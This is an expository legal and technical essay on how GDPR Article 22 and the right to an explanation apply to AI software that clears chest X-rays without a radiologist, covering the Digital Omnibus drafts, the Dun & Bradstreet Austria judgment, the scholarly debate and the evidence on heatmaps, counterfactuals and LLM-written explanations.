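Under Article 22(3), a patient who consents to an automated decision can still obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. The same applies to decisions based on a contract. The Court of Justice held in SCHUFA that a law authorising automated decisions must provide at least these three safeguards.

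When software has cleared an X-ray, human intervention means that a radiologist reads the film. The radiologist must meet the standard of meaningful involvement described earlier and consider anything the patient adds. Because of automation bias, the radiologist should preferably form an opinion before seeing the software's mark.

Patients who use their right to express a point of view can supply information that the software never had. A radiologist who hears that the patient has smoked for forty years and is losing weight may recommend a CT scan even if the X-ray looks clear.

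Contesting a diagnosis is harder than contesting a refused loan. A bank can grant the loan after all, but revising a report doesn't alter the state of a patient's lungs, and most patients can't offer medical arguments. They can reasonably challenge the hospital's decision not to investigate further. The hospital would then have to review the case with a second reading, a comparison with older films and perhaps a CT scan or a specialist's opinion.

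The GDPR does not list these steps. Article 22 probably entitles the patient to a new decision by a competent human, while the standard of medical care determines whether that human must order a scan. Article 12 gives the hospital up to a month, or three in complex cases, to respond to the request, but the standard of care would normally require a doctor who suspects lung cancer to act much sooner.

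All of this depends on the patient making a request. People who receive a normal result usually have no reason to contest it. The few patients whose films the software wrongly cleared would get the same letter as the many whose result was correct.

The "suitable measures" required by Article 22(4) should therefore include some that don't depend on a patient's request. A hospital could keep the films of patients with alarming symptoms away from the software and have radiologists re-read a sample of the rest. It could also tell every patient with a cleared film that no doctor has read it, and when to come back if symptoms persist. In the invented case, this notice might have brought the patient back well before 14 months had passed.

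### The proposed new Article 22

A hospital would still need explicit consent or a specific law to use software as in version B under both the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 and the Council's drafts of April to June 2026. The Commission's proposal, part of a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, would replace only the first two paragraphs of Article 22 and leave the restriction on health data as it is.

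The Commission's text would keep the three existing grounds but relax the one for contracts, so that an automated decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have made it. A private clinic could then rely on its contract with a patient even if it employs radiologists. But for an X-ray, the clinic would still have to pass the second test.

EDRi welcomed the first compromise text, but in April 2026 the Council Presidency, the government that chairs the Council's meetings, brought back a milder version of the amendment. Its explanatory note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), describes it as preserving "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". The GDPR's three grounds stay the same, and the easier contract test appears only in a recital. Courts use recitals to interpret a regulation, but a recital cannot override the articles, so the Presidency's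 version would give controllers less certainty than the Commission's wording.

A later draft, dated 21 May (Council of the EU, 2026), adds to the recital that a controller with several equally effective automated methods should use the less intrusive one. It moves the restriction on health data to a new paragraph 3 but still refers only to explicit consent and substantial public interest. The Presidency left both the article and the recital unchanged in its next text, according to its 11 June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026).

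The Council had planned to agree on its position at the end of June, but Germany and seven other states asked for more time and the item came off the agenda, according to the industry association AAVIT's *Digital Omnibus* (2026). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the Council reached agreement on 21 October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. White's summary of the main changes in this mandate mentions none to automated decisions, which suggests that the June wording survived, though a news summary could easily leave out a small amendment.

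The European Parliament's civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June. It largely keeps the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier civil liberties committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The draft does not bind Parliament, whose position Rudl expects in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council can start only once Parliament has a position, and the wording may change again.

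The package would also add an exception to Article 9 for sensitive data in the development and operation of AI. As Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Daten-Omnibus*, the Council's version covers such data only if they are present incidentally, and a company that finds them must delete them if technically possible. A manufacturer that trains a program on chest X-rays collects health data on purpose, so the exception would not apply. A hospital could not use the exception for version B either, because the Council's draft of Article 22 does not include it among the grounds for automated decisions based on health data.

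## Does the GDPR give a right to an explanation?

The GDPR gives a right to an explanation of solely automated decisions. The Court of Justice settled this on 27 February 2025, in a case about a refused mobile phone contract. If software clears a patient's X-ray and no human reads it (version B), the patient can ask the hospital to explain how the software reached that result. Scholars had argued about this right since 2016 because the GDPR's wording was ambiguous. Their arguments still bear on how far the right reaches.

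### The wording

Articles 13, 14 and 15 all require the controller to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, as well as the significance and "envisaged consequences" of those decisions for the person. This duty applies "at least" to decisions of the kind described in Article 22. The three articles differ mainly in when they apply.

| Provision | When it applies | What it gives the patient |
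|---|---|---|
| Article 13(2)(f) | When the hospital collects data from the patient | Meaningful information about the logic involved |
| Article 14(2)(g) | When the hospital gets the data elsewhere, normally within a month | The same |
| Article 15(1)(h) | When the patient asks, including after the decision | The same |
| Article 22(3) | After an automated decision based on a contract or consent | Human intervention, a chance to express a view, and a right to contest the decision |
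| Recital 71 | As a guide to interpreting the articles | Those three safeguards, "specific information", and a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment" |

Only Recital 71 mentions a right to an explanation, and its wording is ambiguous. It mentions human intervention before "such assessment", so the explanation could concern the new decision a radiologist makes on review rather than the software's original result.

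### The case against a right to an explanation

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote in a short paper for machine learning researchers that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation", and the press took up the phrase. *Meaningful information and the right to explanation* (Selbst and Powles, 2017) reports that the first version of Goodman and Flaxman's paper relied on Recital 71, and that a later version relied on Articles 13 and 14 instead.

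Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, replied that the GDPR contains only a limited "right to be informed". They separate explanations of how a system works in general from explanations of a specific decision. They also separate explanations given before a decision from those given afterwards. Before the X-ray, for example, a hospital could say that the program gives every film a score and clears those below a threshold. Only afterwards could it say why this patient's film scored low, perhaps because the program took the tumour's shadow for part of a rib. Wachter and colleagues accept that the GDPR requires the general explanation but deny that it requires the specific one. Their argument has four premises:

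1. Recital 71 creates no right. Article 22(3) lists three safeguards, and an explanation is not among them. The Court of Justice held in 1989 that a recital may cast light on a rule but "cannot in itself constitute such a rule".
2. The legislators left the explanation out of the article on purpose. The European Commission's 2012 proposal had none. The European Parliament wanted to put one in the article and the Council wanted it in a recital. The final text followed the Council.
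3. Articles 13 and 14 apply too early. A hospital owes this information around the time it obtains the data, and nobody can explain a decision that nobody has made yet.
4. Article 15 means the same as Articles 13 and 14 because it uses the same words. A patient can invoke it after the decision, but "envisaged consequences" still looks to the future, and the German text speaks of intended consequences. Legislators who wanted to cover specific decisions could have repeated the recital's phrase.

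Wachter and colleagues concede that the wording of Article 15 does not settle the matter. They therefore look to the 1995 Data Protection Directive, which the GDPR replaced and which gave people "knowledge of the logic involved" in automatic processing. Controllers in France and the United Kingdom had to name the factors they considered but not the exact weight of each. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let the credit agency SCHUFA keep its scoring formula, weights and comparison groups secret. German law also had a separate right to hear the main reasons for an unfavourable automated decision, which would have been unnecessary if the "logic involved" already included them.

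Austrian practice was less uniform. In 2007 the data protection commission stated that the logic could include the criteria and their weights, and that the extent to which trade secrets limited disclosure had to be assessed case by case. The Court of Justice later took a similar approach to trade secrets in an Austrian case.

### Do the premises hold?

Selbst and Powles argue that the right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" is a right to an explanation, whatever one calls it. In their view, the information must be meaningful to the data subject, who usually has no technical training. It must also enable that person, for example, to contest the decision or find out whether they have a discrimination claim. They would leave the form of the explanation open so that the law does not rule out useful but complex systems.

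Two other works reached similar conclusions. Malgieri and Comandé (2017), in *Why a Right to Legibility of Automated Decision-Making Exists*, start from the problem that the people affected by many algorithms, and sometimes the controller, cannot understand them, so publishing such an algorithm would not be enough. Kaminski (2019), in *The Right to Explanation, Explained*, counts a right to explanation among the GDPR's rules on algorithmic accountability. She argues that the debate over this one right had obscured how much else those rules require.

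Recitals are not binding, but this is weak evidence against a right to an explanation. A recital can guide the interpretation of an unclear article, and "meaningful information about the logic involved" is certainly unclear. Article 22(3) also introduces its list of safeguards with "at least", so the list is only a minimum. In *Slave to the Algorithm?*, Edwards and Veale (2017) point out that Article 22(4), which covers health data and therefore matters for hospitals, requires "suitable measures" without listing any. One could therefore rely more heavily there on the full list in Recital 71. They still considered the recital an unreliable basis for a right across the whole EU.

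The drafting history is also weaker evidence than it looks. Selbst and Powles note that many proposals failed during the negotiations, and that the negotiators may have thought other articles already covered explanations. Parliament's draft required a human assessment and an explanation of the decision reached after it, so moving that duty to a recital is little evidence of whether a controller must explain what its software did.

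Selbst and Powles dispute the premise about timing. They argue that most trained models are deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. Anyone with the input and a complete explanation of the system could therefore work out the specific decision, even in advance. This is right in principle but doesn't help a patient much. A complete description of a program that reads X-rays could contain millions of numbers, and a description short enough to understand would not show why the program cleared one particular film. The distinction between general and specific explanations therefore still holds for clinical AI. Selbst and Powles's test of usefulness is a better argument, since a patient can hardly contest a result with information that applies equally to every other patient.

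That test also counters the premise about Article 15, because the same words can require different information at different times. When a hospital collects the data, it can give only a general account, but once the software has cleared the film, the hospital has a result to explain. National practice under the old directive carries limited weight, because the directive did not require the information to be "meaningful" or include a right to contest the decision. Selbst and Powles therefore had the stronger reading even before the Court ruled, although the text did not exclude the other one.

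The data protection authorities' guidelines support both answers. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) quotes a passage from them saying that Article 15 requires information about consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision". But the 2017 draft of the guidelines also stated that people can challenge a decision only if they "fully understand how it has been made and on what basis".

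Casey (2018), in *The Next Chapter in the GDPR's "Right to Explanation" Debate*, expected data protection authorities, not scholars, to settle the dispute in practice, but some national courts acted first. In March 2021, the Amsterdam District Court required the taxi platform Ola under Article 15 to explain the logic of an automated decision (Mostowy, 2022). *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) still maintained that the GDPR contains no general right to an explanation.

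### Is an explanation the right remedy?

Edwards and Veale doubt that an explanation would help most people harmed by algorithms, even if the GDPR guaranteed one. Many want the decision undone rather than explained. In the *Google Spain* case, for instance, Mario Costeja González wanted Google to remove a link to an old notice about his debts, and apparently had no interest in why the search engine ranked it so high.

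Edwards and Veale also point out that data protection rights belong to individuals, while algorithms often harm groups. A program may miss more disease in ethnic minorities, as some studies of chest X-ray software have found, but a patient could not discover this from an explanation of their own X-ray result. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive a right that looks powerful but rarely helps them. They would put more effort into impact assessments, certification, and reviews of whole systems by regulators and independent organisations.

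This objection is strong in medicine because an explanation cannot give back the 14 months of treatment that the patient with the missed tumour lost. An explanation is useful mainly after doctors have found the cancer. The patient may then want to know whether the software received a bad image or someone had set the threshold too high, because the answer affects whom to sue. Reviews of whole systems could prevent more errors but would not show what happened in this patient's case.

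This affects what counts as fulfilling the right, not whether the right exists. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) draws a lesson from Edwards and Veale that applies under any statute: an accurate account of what influenced a result may still fail as an explanation because it does not help the person challenge the decision or get an error corrected.

### The refused phone contract

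In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused to conclude or extend a contract with a customer known as CK, which would have cost her only €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by the company now called Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to disclose meaningful information about the logic involved. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy meant it did not have to tell her more. On 23 October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court ruled against it. The company had told CK only that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting", and she could not tell from this how it had arrived at her score.

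That ruling became final, but the company gave CK no new information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had already done enough. CK then sued in the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out exactly what information the company was required to give her.

The Vienna court appointed an expert, who said the company should disclose the data about CK that it had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The company should also provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

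The court had good reason to want such a check. The information CK had received showed that her credit was very good, yet the operator had rejected her as not creditworthy. In the court's view, there were clear signs that the company's account did not match what it had done.

In February 2022 the Vienna court therefore referred questions to the Court of Justice. It asked what makes information "meaningful" and whether the information must be good enough for the person to contest the decision effectively. It also asked whether the person must be able to verify the information, what happens if verification would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, and whether Austria could exclude access whenever a trade secret was at stake. The Court of Justice suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. The Vienna court then maintained its questions because that judgment had not answered them.

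### The right to learn what the software actually did

The Court of Justice held that the person may require the controller to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to obtain a specific result. It based this on the wording, context and purpose of Article 15(1)(h).

The Court compared language versions to interpret the wording. The Dutch text requires useful information and the Romanian text relevant information, while the English "meaningful" and its German equivalent can mean both intelligible and valuable. The Court treated these meanings as complementary, so the information must satisfy all of them. It also read "logic" broadly, since the Czech version refers to procedure and the Polish version to principles. As for context, Article 12 requires controllers to communicate in a concise, transparent and intelligible form.

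The Court's strongest argument was based on the purpose of Article 15(1)(h). People who cannot understand the reasons for an automated decision cannot properly express their view of it or contest it, so without an explanation the rights in Article 22(3) would lose much of their value. The Court also cited Recital 71 and concluded that Article 15(1)(h) gives "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and of its result.

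The final ruling omits the reference to the result and mentions only the procedure and principles. A controller would still find it difficult to use this omission to justify a general description, partly because of the words "actually applied". The Court also held that the company must explain the difference between the good result it had reported to CK and the bad one it had apparently given the operator, which a general description of the scoring system could not do.

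The Court also held that neither a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step is a sufficient explanation by itself, because neither is concise and intelligible. But a controller cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice press release that does not bind the Court, adds that they must also be able to understand how the controller used that data.

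One method the Court suggested is to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. CK might have learned, for example, that she would have passed with a different address or age. The Court said only that the Vienna court "could" find this sufficient, so the method is neither compulsory nor always enough. It also suits a credit score based on a handful of factors better than an X-ray, because an X-ray has no obvious equivalent to a factor such as an address.

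### Trade secrets

The company could not rely on trade secrecy to refuse an explanation outright. Under the judgment, a controller that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's protected data must give the allegedly protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. Under Recital 63, the result should not be a refusal of all information.

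Under Austrian law, people generally had no right of access if it would endanger a business or trade secret. The Court held that the GDPR precludes such a rule, because EU law requires case-by-case balancing and a member state cannot fix the result in advance.

This matters in healthcare because the secrets usually belong to the manufacturer, while the patient's request goes to the hospital. The hospital cannot refuse the request simply because its supplier regards the threshold or the training method as confidential. The Austrian rule that the Court rejected covered the secrets of third parties as well as those of the controller.

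A hospital may never have received the details it would need to give the patient, unlike the company in CK's case, which had produced the score itself. If the supplier runs the software for the hospital as its processor, the data protection authority can demand information directly from the supplier under Article 58. A manufacturer that only sells a program for the hospital's own computers, and never handles patients' data, is not a processor. The hospital should therefore secure the necessary information in the purchase contract, since the program's complexity will not excuse a failure to provide it later.

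### Which side was right?

| Issue | Wachter and colleagues | Selbst and Powles | Court of Justice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the right | No article grants a right to have a specific decision explained | Articles 13 to 15, supported by Article 22 | Article 15(1)(h), interpreted with Recital 71 and Article 22(3) |
| Scope of the explanation | The system in general | Whatever the person needs to exercise their rights, which normally includes their own case | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data |
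| Formula or code | The controller can usually keep it secret | The form is flexible, but a layperson must be able to use the information | A formula alone does not suffice |
| Trade secrets | They could heavily curtail the right | They have no automatic priority | An authority or court balances the interests in each case |

The Court agreed with Selbst and Powles that the GDPR gives a right to an explanation. It found the right in the article they had emphasised, compared language versions as they had, and assessed the information by what the person needs to do with it. The Court also rejected the view that the right of access covers only information about how a system works in general.

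Wachter and colleagues were right on some points. The Court used Recital 71 to interpret an article, not as a separate rule, and people have no general claim to the formula or the code. Wachter and colleagues had also warned that any right to an explanation would cover only a narrow range of decisions. The holding refers only to automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22(1). The Court's suggestion of telling people how different data would have changed the result resembles the method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in 2017.

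CK's experience supports Edwards and Veale, although the Court did not have to consider whether an explanation is a good remedy. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in her favour and the judgment in Luxembourg, and the Vienna court then still had to decide what the company must tell her. Few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for that long, and a patient with cancer, who has much more at stake, may not have the time.

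### Decisions that are only partly automated

The biggest open question is whether patients have a right to an explanation of the software's logic when, as in version A, a radiologist can see the software's mark while reading the film. The judgment neither grants this right nor expressly rules it out.

The best textual argument for a wider right is the phrase "at least in those cases", which suggests that controllers may sometimes owe the information in other cases. *Enslaving the Algorithm* (Edwards and Veale, 2018) says it is unclear whether all the limits of Article 22 also apply to Article 15, but takes the view that they do not. The Court's reasoning also offers some support. The Court described the right of access as necessary for exercising other rights, including the right to compensation, and a patient may need compensation whether or not a radiologist looked at the image.

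However, the Court said the main purpose of this information is to let people use their rights under Article 22(3), which the patient in version A does not have. "At least" may also mean only that controllers are free to explain more than they must. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making* (2025) treats the GDPR right as applying to solely automated decisions. A national court would probably do the same unless the Court of Justice extended the right, so the patient in version A should not count on having it.

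That patient can still obtain a copy of the software's mark under the general right of access, because the mark is personal data, and it may already show that the program missed the tumour. If the radiologist merely signed whatever the software produced, the decision was solely automated and the patient can demand the explanation. After SCHUFA, the same may be true if the software's result largely determined the report. The AI Act also gives a separate right to an explanation, which does not require a solely automated decision but applies only to certain high-risk systems.

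In version C, if software alone determined a patient's place in the queue and the ranking had a significant effect, the patient could ask why the program ranked the film so low. A radiologist's later reading would not remove this right, because the explanation concerns the ranking, not the radiologist's report.

A hospital must also explain a decision that it made unlawfully, for example by using the software as in version B without the patient's explicit consent or an authorising law. Article 15(1)(h) refers to the decisions described in Article 22(1), whether or not an exception permits them. The hospital might argue that there was no lawful decision to contest, and so nothing to explain, because the safeguards in Article 22(3) apply to decisions permitted by contract or consent. That reading would perversely give patients weaker rights against a hospital that had ignored the prohibition.

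### Can the patient check the explanation?

The Vienna court had worried that a controller could give false information. The Court of Justice dealt with only part of this problem. People can use the general right of access to check whether the data about them are correct, and CK could demand the credit profile the company had actually sent to the operator. But the Court did not endorse the expert's list of comparison scores, which would have let her test whether the company had applied the same rule to everyone.

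If a hospital said that the software found no suspicious shadow on the film, the patient likewise could not tell whether this described how the program really worked or was only a plausible account written afterwards. Article 15 requires the hospital to describe what the software actually did, so an invented account would breach it. To prove the breach, the patient would probably need an authority or a court to examine the program with an expert's help.

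## What can an explanation of a clinical AI output contain, and does it help?

The GDPR entitles the patient to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles that the hospital's software actually applied. This is easy to give for some clinical scores, which are short formulas that anyone can check with a calculator. It is harder for a neural network that reads X-rays, because the usual methods of explanation only approximate how the network reached its output and can mislead doctors as well as patients.

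### A score with a known formula

Suppose a program on a hospital ward estimates each patient's risk of becoming seriously ill within a day. It alone decides whether to call a doctor, so Article 22 very probably applies. The program uses the patient's age, breathing rate and lactate, a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues get too little oxygen:

log-odds = −6 + 0.05 × age + 1.2 (if lactate is raised) + 0.8 (if breathing is fast)

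Log-odds express a probability on a scale where the effects of separate factors can be added. The program converts log-odds *L* back into a probability using the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−*L*)), where e is about 2.718. It raises an alarm when that probability reaches 15%.

A 60-year-old patient has raised lactate but breathes normally. The log-odds are −6 + 3 + 1.2 = −1.8, which is a risk of 14.2%, so no alarm sounds and no doctor comes.

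A feature-by-feature account lists what each factor contributed to this result. A contribution only makes sense in comparison with some other patient, and the choice of that patient matters. Here are two comparisons, both with patients who have normal lactate and normal breathing:

| | Compared with a patient of 50 | Compared with a patient of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | −3.5 (2.9%) | −2.5 (7.6%) |
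| Age 60 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Raised lactate | +1.2 | +1.2 |
| Normal breathing | 0 | 0 |
| Result | −1.8 (14.2%) | −1.8 (14.2%) |

Both columns are correct, but age raises the risk in one and lowers it in the other. A hospital that gives a patient such a list should therefore say what the comparison is.

A counterfactual describes what would have had to be different for the result to change. This patient's risk would have been 26.9% with fast breathing, or 15.4% at age 62. Either change would have set off the alarm.

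The counterfactual about age is true and shows that the case was close, but it is nearly useless to the patient, who cannot change their age and has no reason to think the hospital recorded it wrongly. The counterfactual about breathing is useful if the recorded rate is wrong. For example, if a nurse copied the rate from an earlier round and the patient was in fact breathing fast, the patient has a ground for contesting the decision and proof that the mistake mattered. If the record is right, the patient learns only that a sicker person would have got a doctor.

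Neither counterfactual covers the hospital's own choices, such as the alarm threshold. If the hospital had set it at 14%, a doctor would have come. The Court of Justice suggested counterfactuals about the person's data, which do not include the threshold. An explanation that follows this suggestion strictly could therefore omit the number the patient has most reason to dispute. The hospital should include the threshold anyway, because it is part of the procedure actually applied.

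Even the complete formula does not show whether it is right. If the true effect of raised lactate were 1.5 instead of 1.2, the patient's risk would be 18.2% and the program should have raised the alarm. Finding such an error requires comparing the program's predictions with what happened to many patients.

### Why an image network is harder to explain

A digital X-ray may consist of several million pixels, each a number for brightness. A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers in many layers, using weights learned in training, to produce a score. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that such a model often has millions of these weights, so inspecting it would not help a doctor understand its reasoning. A printout of every calculation would not meet the Court of Justice's standard either.

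The individual inputs to an image model are also meaningless on their own. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* that a raised glucose value means something to a doctor but a single grey pixel does not. An explanation of an X-ray result therefore has no equivalent of the line "raised lactate: +1.2".

Most methods for explaining image networks are post-hoc, meaning they approximate the behaviour of a finished network from outside. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, objects that an explanation that matched the network completely would be the network itself, so any simpler one must be wrong somewhere. This is a problem for a hospital that has to describe what its software "actually" did.

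Suppose the program in the invented case scores films from 0 to 100, and the hospital sends films that score 10 or more to a radiologist. The patient's film scored 8.

### Heatmaps

A heatmap, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image that most influenced the result. The simplest version calculates how much the score would change if each pixel were slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels with the largest effect. Grad-CAM, a popular version, produces maps that are easy to look at but coarse. It does a similar calculation for a late layer of the network, where each value represents a whole region of the image, and then enlarges the result to the size of the image.

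Coarse heatmaps are a problem when the tumour is small. Harvard Catalyst's *Approach to demystify black box AI not ready for prime time* reports that in a 2022 study of chest X-rays, heatmaps were consistently worse than radiologists at locating disease. AuntMinnie's *Solving the 'black box'* reports that the gap was widest for small findings and those with complex shapes, and that the heatmaps were better where the network was more confident. An early tumour on an X-ray with a low score is therefore close to the worst case, because the tumour is small and the network's confidence is low.

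A heatmap also shows which parts of an image influenced the score, but not how. Colour over the tumour could mean that the shadow raised the score, though not enough. If the map shows only the strength of the effect, the colour could also mean that the shadow lowered the score because it resembled part of a rib. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which post-hoc methods produced reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

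### Covering up parts of the film

Feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the result, like the points for age and lactate above. One method, LIME, divides the film into patches, hides them in many combinations and runs each altered film through the network. It then fits a simple formula that predicts the score from the patches left visible. Another method, SHAP, divides the difference between this film's score and the average score among the features. Each feature's share is the average change in the score when that feature is added to many combinations of the others.

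This approach could help the patient decide whom to sue. If an expert covers the tumour with ordinary lung texture and the score falls from 8 to 1, the tumour accounted for most of the score, and the threshold was too high to catch it. If the score falls only from 8 to 7, the tumour hardly affected the result, and the error probably comes from how the manufacturer trained the program.

However, an altered film may not resemble any real X-ray, so a grey square over a lung could change the score simply because the training films contained no grey squares. Cinà and colleagues note that people can deliberately fool SHAP, and recommend keeping such unrealistic inputs out of its calculations. The result also depends on the comparison chosen, as it does with the patient's age.

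Different methods can also give different explanations of the same result. A hospital facing a claim could try several and hand over the most favourable explanation, so it should choose a method before any dispute arises.

### Similar films and redrawn films

An example-based explanation shows earlier films that resemble the patient's. Before it produces a score, a network turns each film into a list of numbers. A computer can search for earlier films with similar lists and show them with their confirmed diagnoses. If the closest matches show healthy people with prominent ribs, a radiologist can guess what kind of mistake occurred. But two films may also match because they came from the same scanner or because both patients stood at an angle. The hospital cannot simply pass on the matching films, because they belong to other patients.

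A related method uses a second network to redraw the patient's image until the first network's score for it crosses the threshold. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians or other users assessed explanations of medical images. In the largest controlled comparison, 118 participants got either redrawn images or one of two kinds of attribution map, and those who got redrawn images scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. The participants were not experts, so the study is weak evidence about doctors but more relevant to patients.

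For the patient with the missed tumour, a redrawn film would show a shadow that would have triggered a warning, perhaps larger or denser than the real one. Like "at 62 you would have had an alarm", this is true, but it helps the patient contest the result only if a radiologist can say that the real shadow was already clear enough to warrant a warning.

### Explanations written by language models

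Unlike a heatmap, a language model can explain a diagnosis in fluent sentences. It writes text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text so far. If it gives the diagnosis first, the reasons that follow are more text that fits the diagnosis, not a record of the calculation behind it. In chain-of-thought output, the model writes out its steps before the answer. These steps can affect the answer, but they may not include everything that influenced it.

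Clinical studies offer some indirect evidence that an AI's stated reasons may not support its answer. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4 diagnosed 20 radiology cases in several formats. It sometimes gave a correct explanation with a wrong diagnosis when it did not reason step by step first. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), a program called CORA answered dermatology questions and cited guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Physicians judged that only 60.6% of the cited sources supported the answer.

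Both studies assessed whether the explanations were correct or well supported, but neither tested whether the text matched the model's computation, which is what matters under the GDPR. A medically sound explanation can still misdescribe what the software did. A hospital could reasonably use a language model to put verified facts about a decision into plain words, but it should not give the model an X-ray and a result and ask it to supply the reasons.

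### Is testing better than explaining?

In 2021 Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam criticised the "false hope" of current explanation methods in healthcare. As Cinà and colleagues summarise the argument, these methods can help people examine a program in general but cannot justify a decision about one patient, because people have only intuition to judge whether the explanation of that decision makes sense. A radiologist who sees a suspicious shadow highlighted in colour will tend to assume that the network responded to it as a radiologist would. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather rely on thorough validation, which tests how well a program performs on patients, including those at hospitals that did not supply its training data.

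Other critics add that doctors already prescribe drugs that work for reasons nobody fully understands. They argue that if trials show a program works, an explanation is secondary.

Cinà and colleagues accept the point about intuition but think it applies mostly to images. In health records, each entry has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether the highlighted factors are sensible. They also argue that a hospital can have both testing and explanations. Trials are slow and expensive and may not represent the patients who later use the product, while an explanation can expose an implausible model before a trial starts. As for drugs, they reply that medicine doesn't treat all its tools alike. For example, only specialists may operate an X-ray machine, because its users need to understand how it can fail.

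Hatherley and colleagues add that doctors rely on each other's explanations, even though these seldom describe what happened in the explaining doctor's brain. A simplified account may also be useful if it helps a doctor predict how the software will respond to a different input. Ethicists disagree about whether explanations are necessary. Of the 44 papers covered by *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, 17 argue that they are and 27 that they are not, at least in some contexts.

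Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger argument about single decisions on chest X-rays. A heatmap cannot show that an X-ray is actually normal, and a hospital that must choose between a good heatmap and a good validation study should choose the study. But a patient who asks for an explanation wants to know whether something went wrong with their own X-ray, and a validation study cannot show that.

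### Do explanations help clinicians catch errors?

If explanations let doctors recognise wrong outputs, they would prevent harm in version A, where a radiologist sees the software's mark while reading the film. Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a randomised experiment published in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states assessed nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and had to decide whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. In six cases they also saw a model's predictions, and 226 of the participants saw a heatmap alongside the predictions.

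Some of the models were reasonably accurate. The researchers had deliberately biased others, for example to predict pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Without any model, participants were right 73% of the time. The figures show the change from that level in percentage points:

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

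The heatmaps should have revealed that the models were biased. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the heatmaps highlighted plainly irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Yet showing them recovered only about two of the 11 points lost, which was not a significant improvement. The experiment was an online survey, and the participants were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better.

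Explanations do not seem to protect radiologists from wrong suggestions, though. Ud Din and colleagues describe an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions in which heatmaps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions, even with numerical details added. The researchers had designed those explanations by hand, so poor software did not cause the result. In another study in the review, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with the software's predictions, and 88.5% when a heatmap was added. The gain from adding the heatmap was well within chance. Forty-five emergency physicians who used heatmaps on chest X-rays in their everyday work did not change their diagnoses.

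Other evidence suggests that heatmaps can help. Hatherley and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists looked for lung lesions on chest X-rays, the kind of film in the invented case. The radiologists were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with heatmaps than with the software's result alone, and they were more likely to overrule the software when it was wrong. Heatmaps may help most with false alarms, because they give the radiologist a spot to check. When the software has missed a tumour, there is no marked spot, so the radiologist still has to search the whole film.

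Written explanations look more promising at first. Spitzer and colleagues randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to work without help or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4. Those who saw chain-of-thought explanations were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that seeing the model's reasoning helps physicians identify and correct its errors.

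The study's figures only weakly support that conclusion. GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), so the radiologists who saw that reasoning had better advice. When the researchers looked only at cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, chain of thought made no significant difference. Where both the diagnosis and any explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the model in 30.4% of cases with chain of thought and 30.6% with the plain output. With a list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, they adopted the wrong first suggestion in 80% of such cases. The safest reading is that the format can greatly increase reliance on errors, but these results don't show that it can reduce it.

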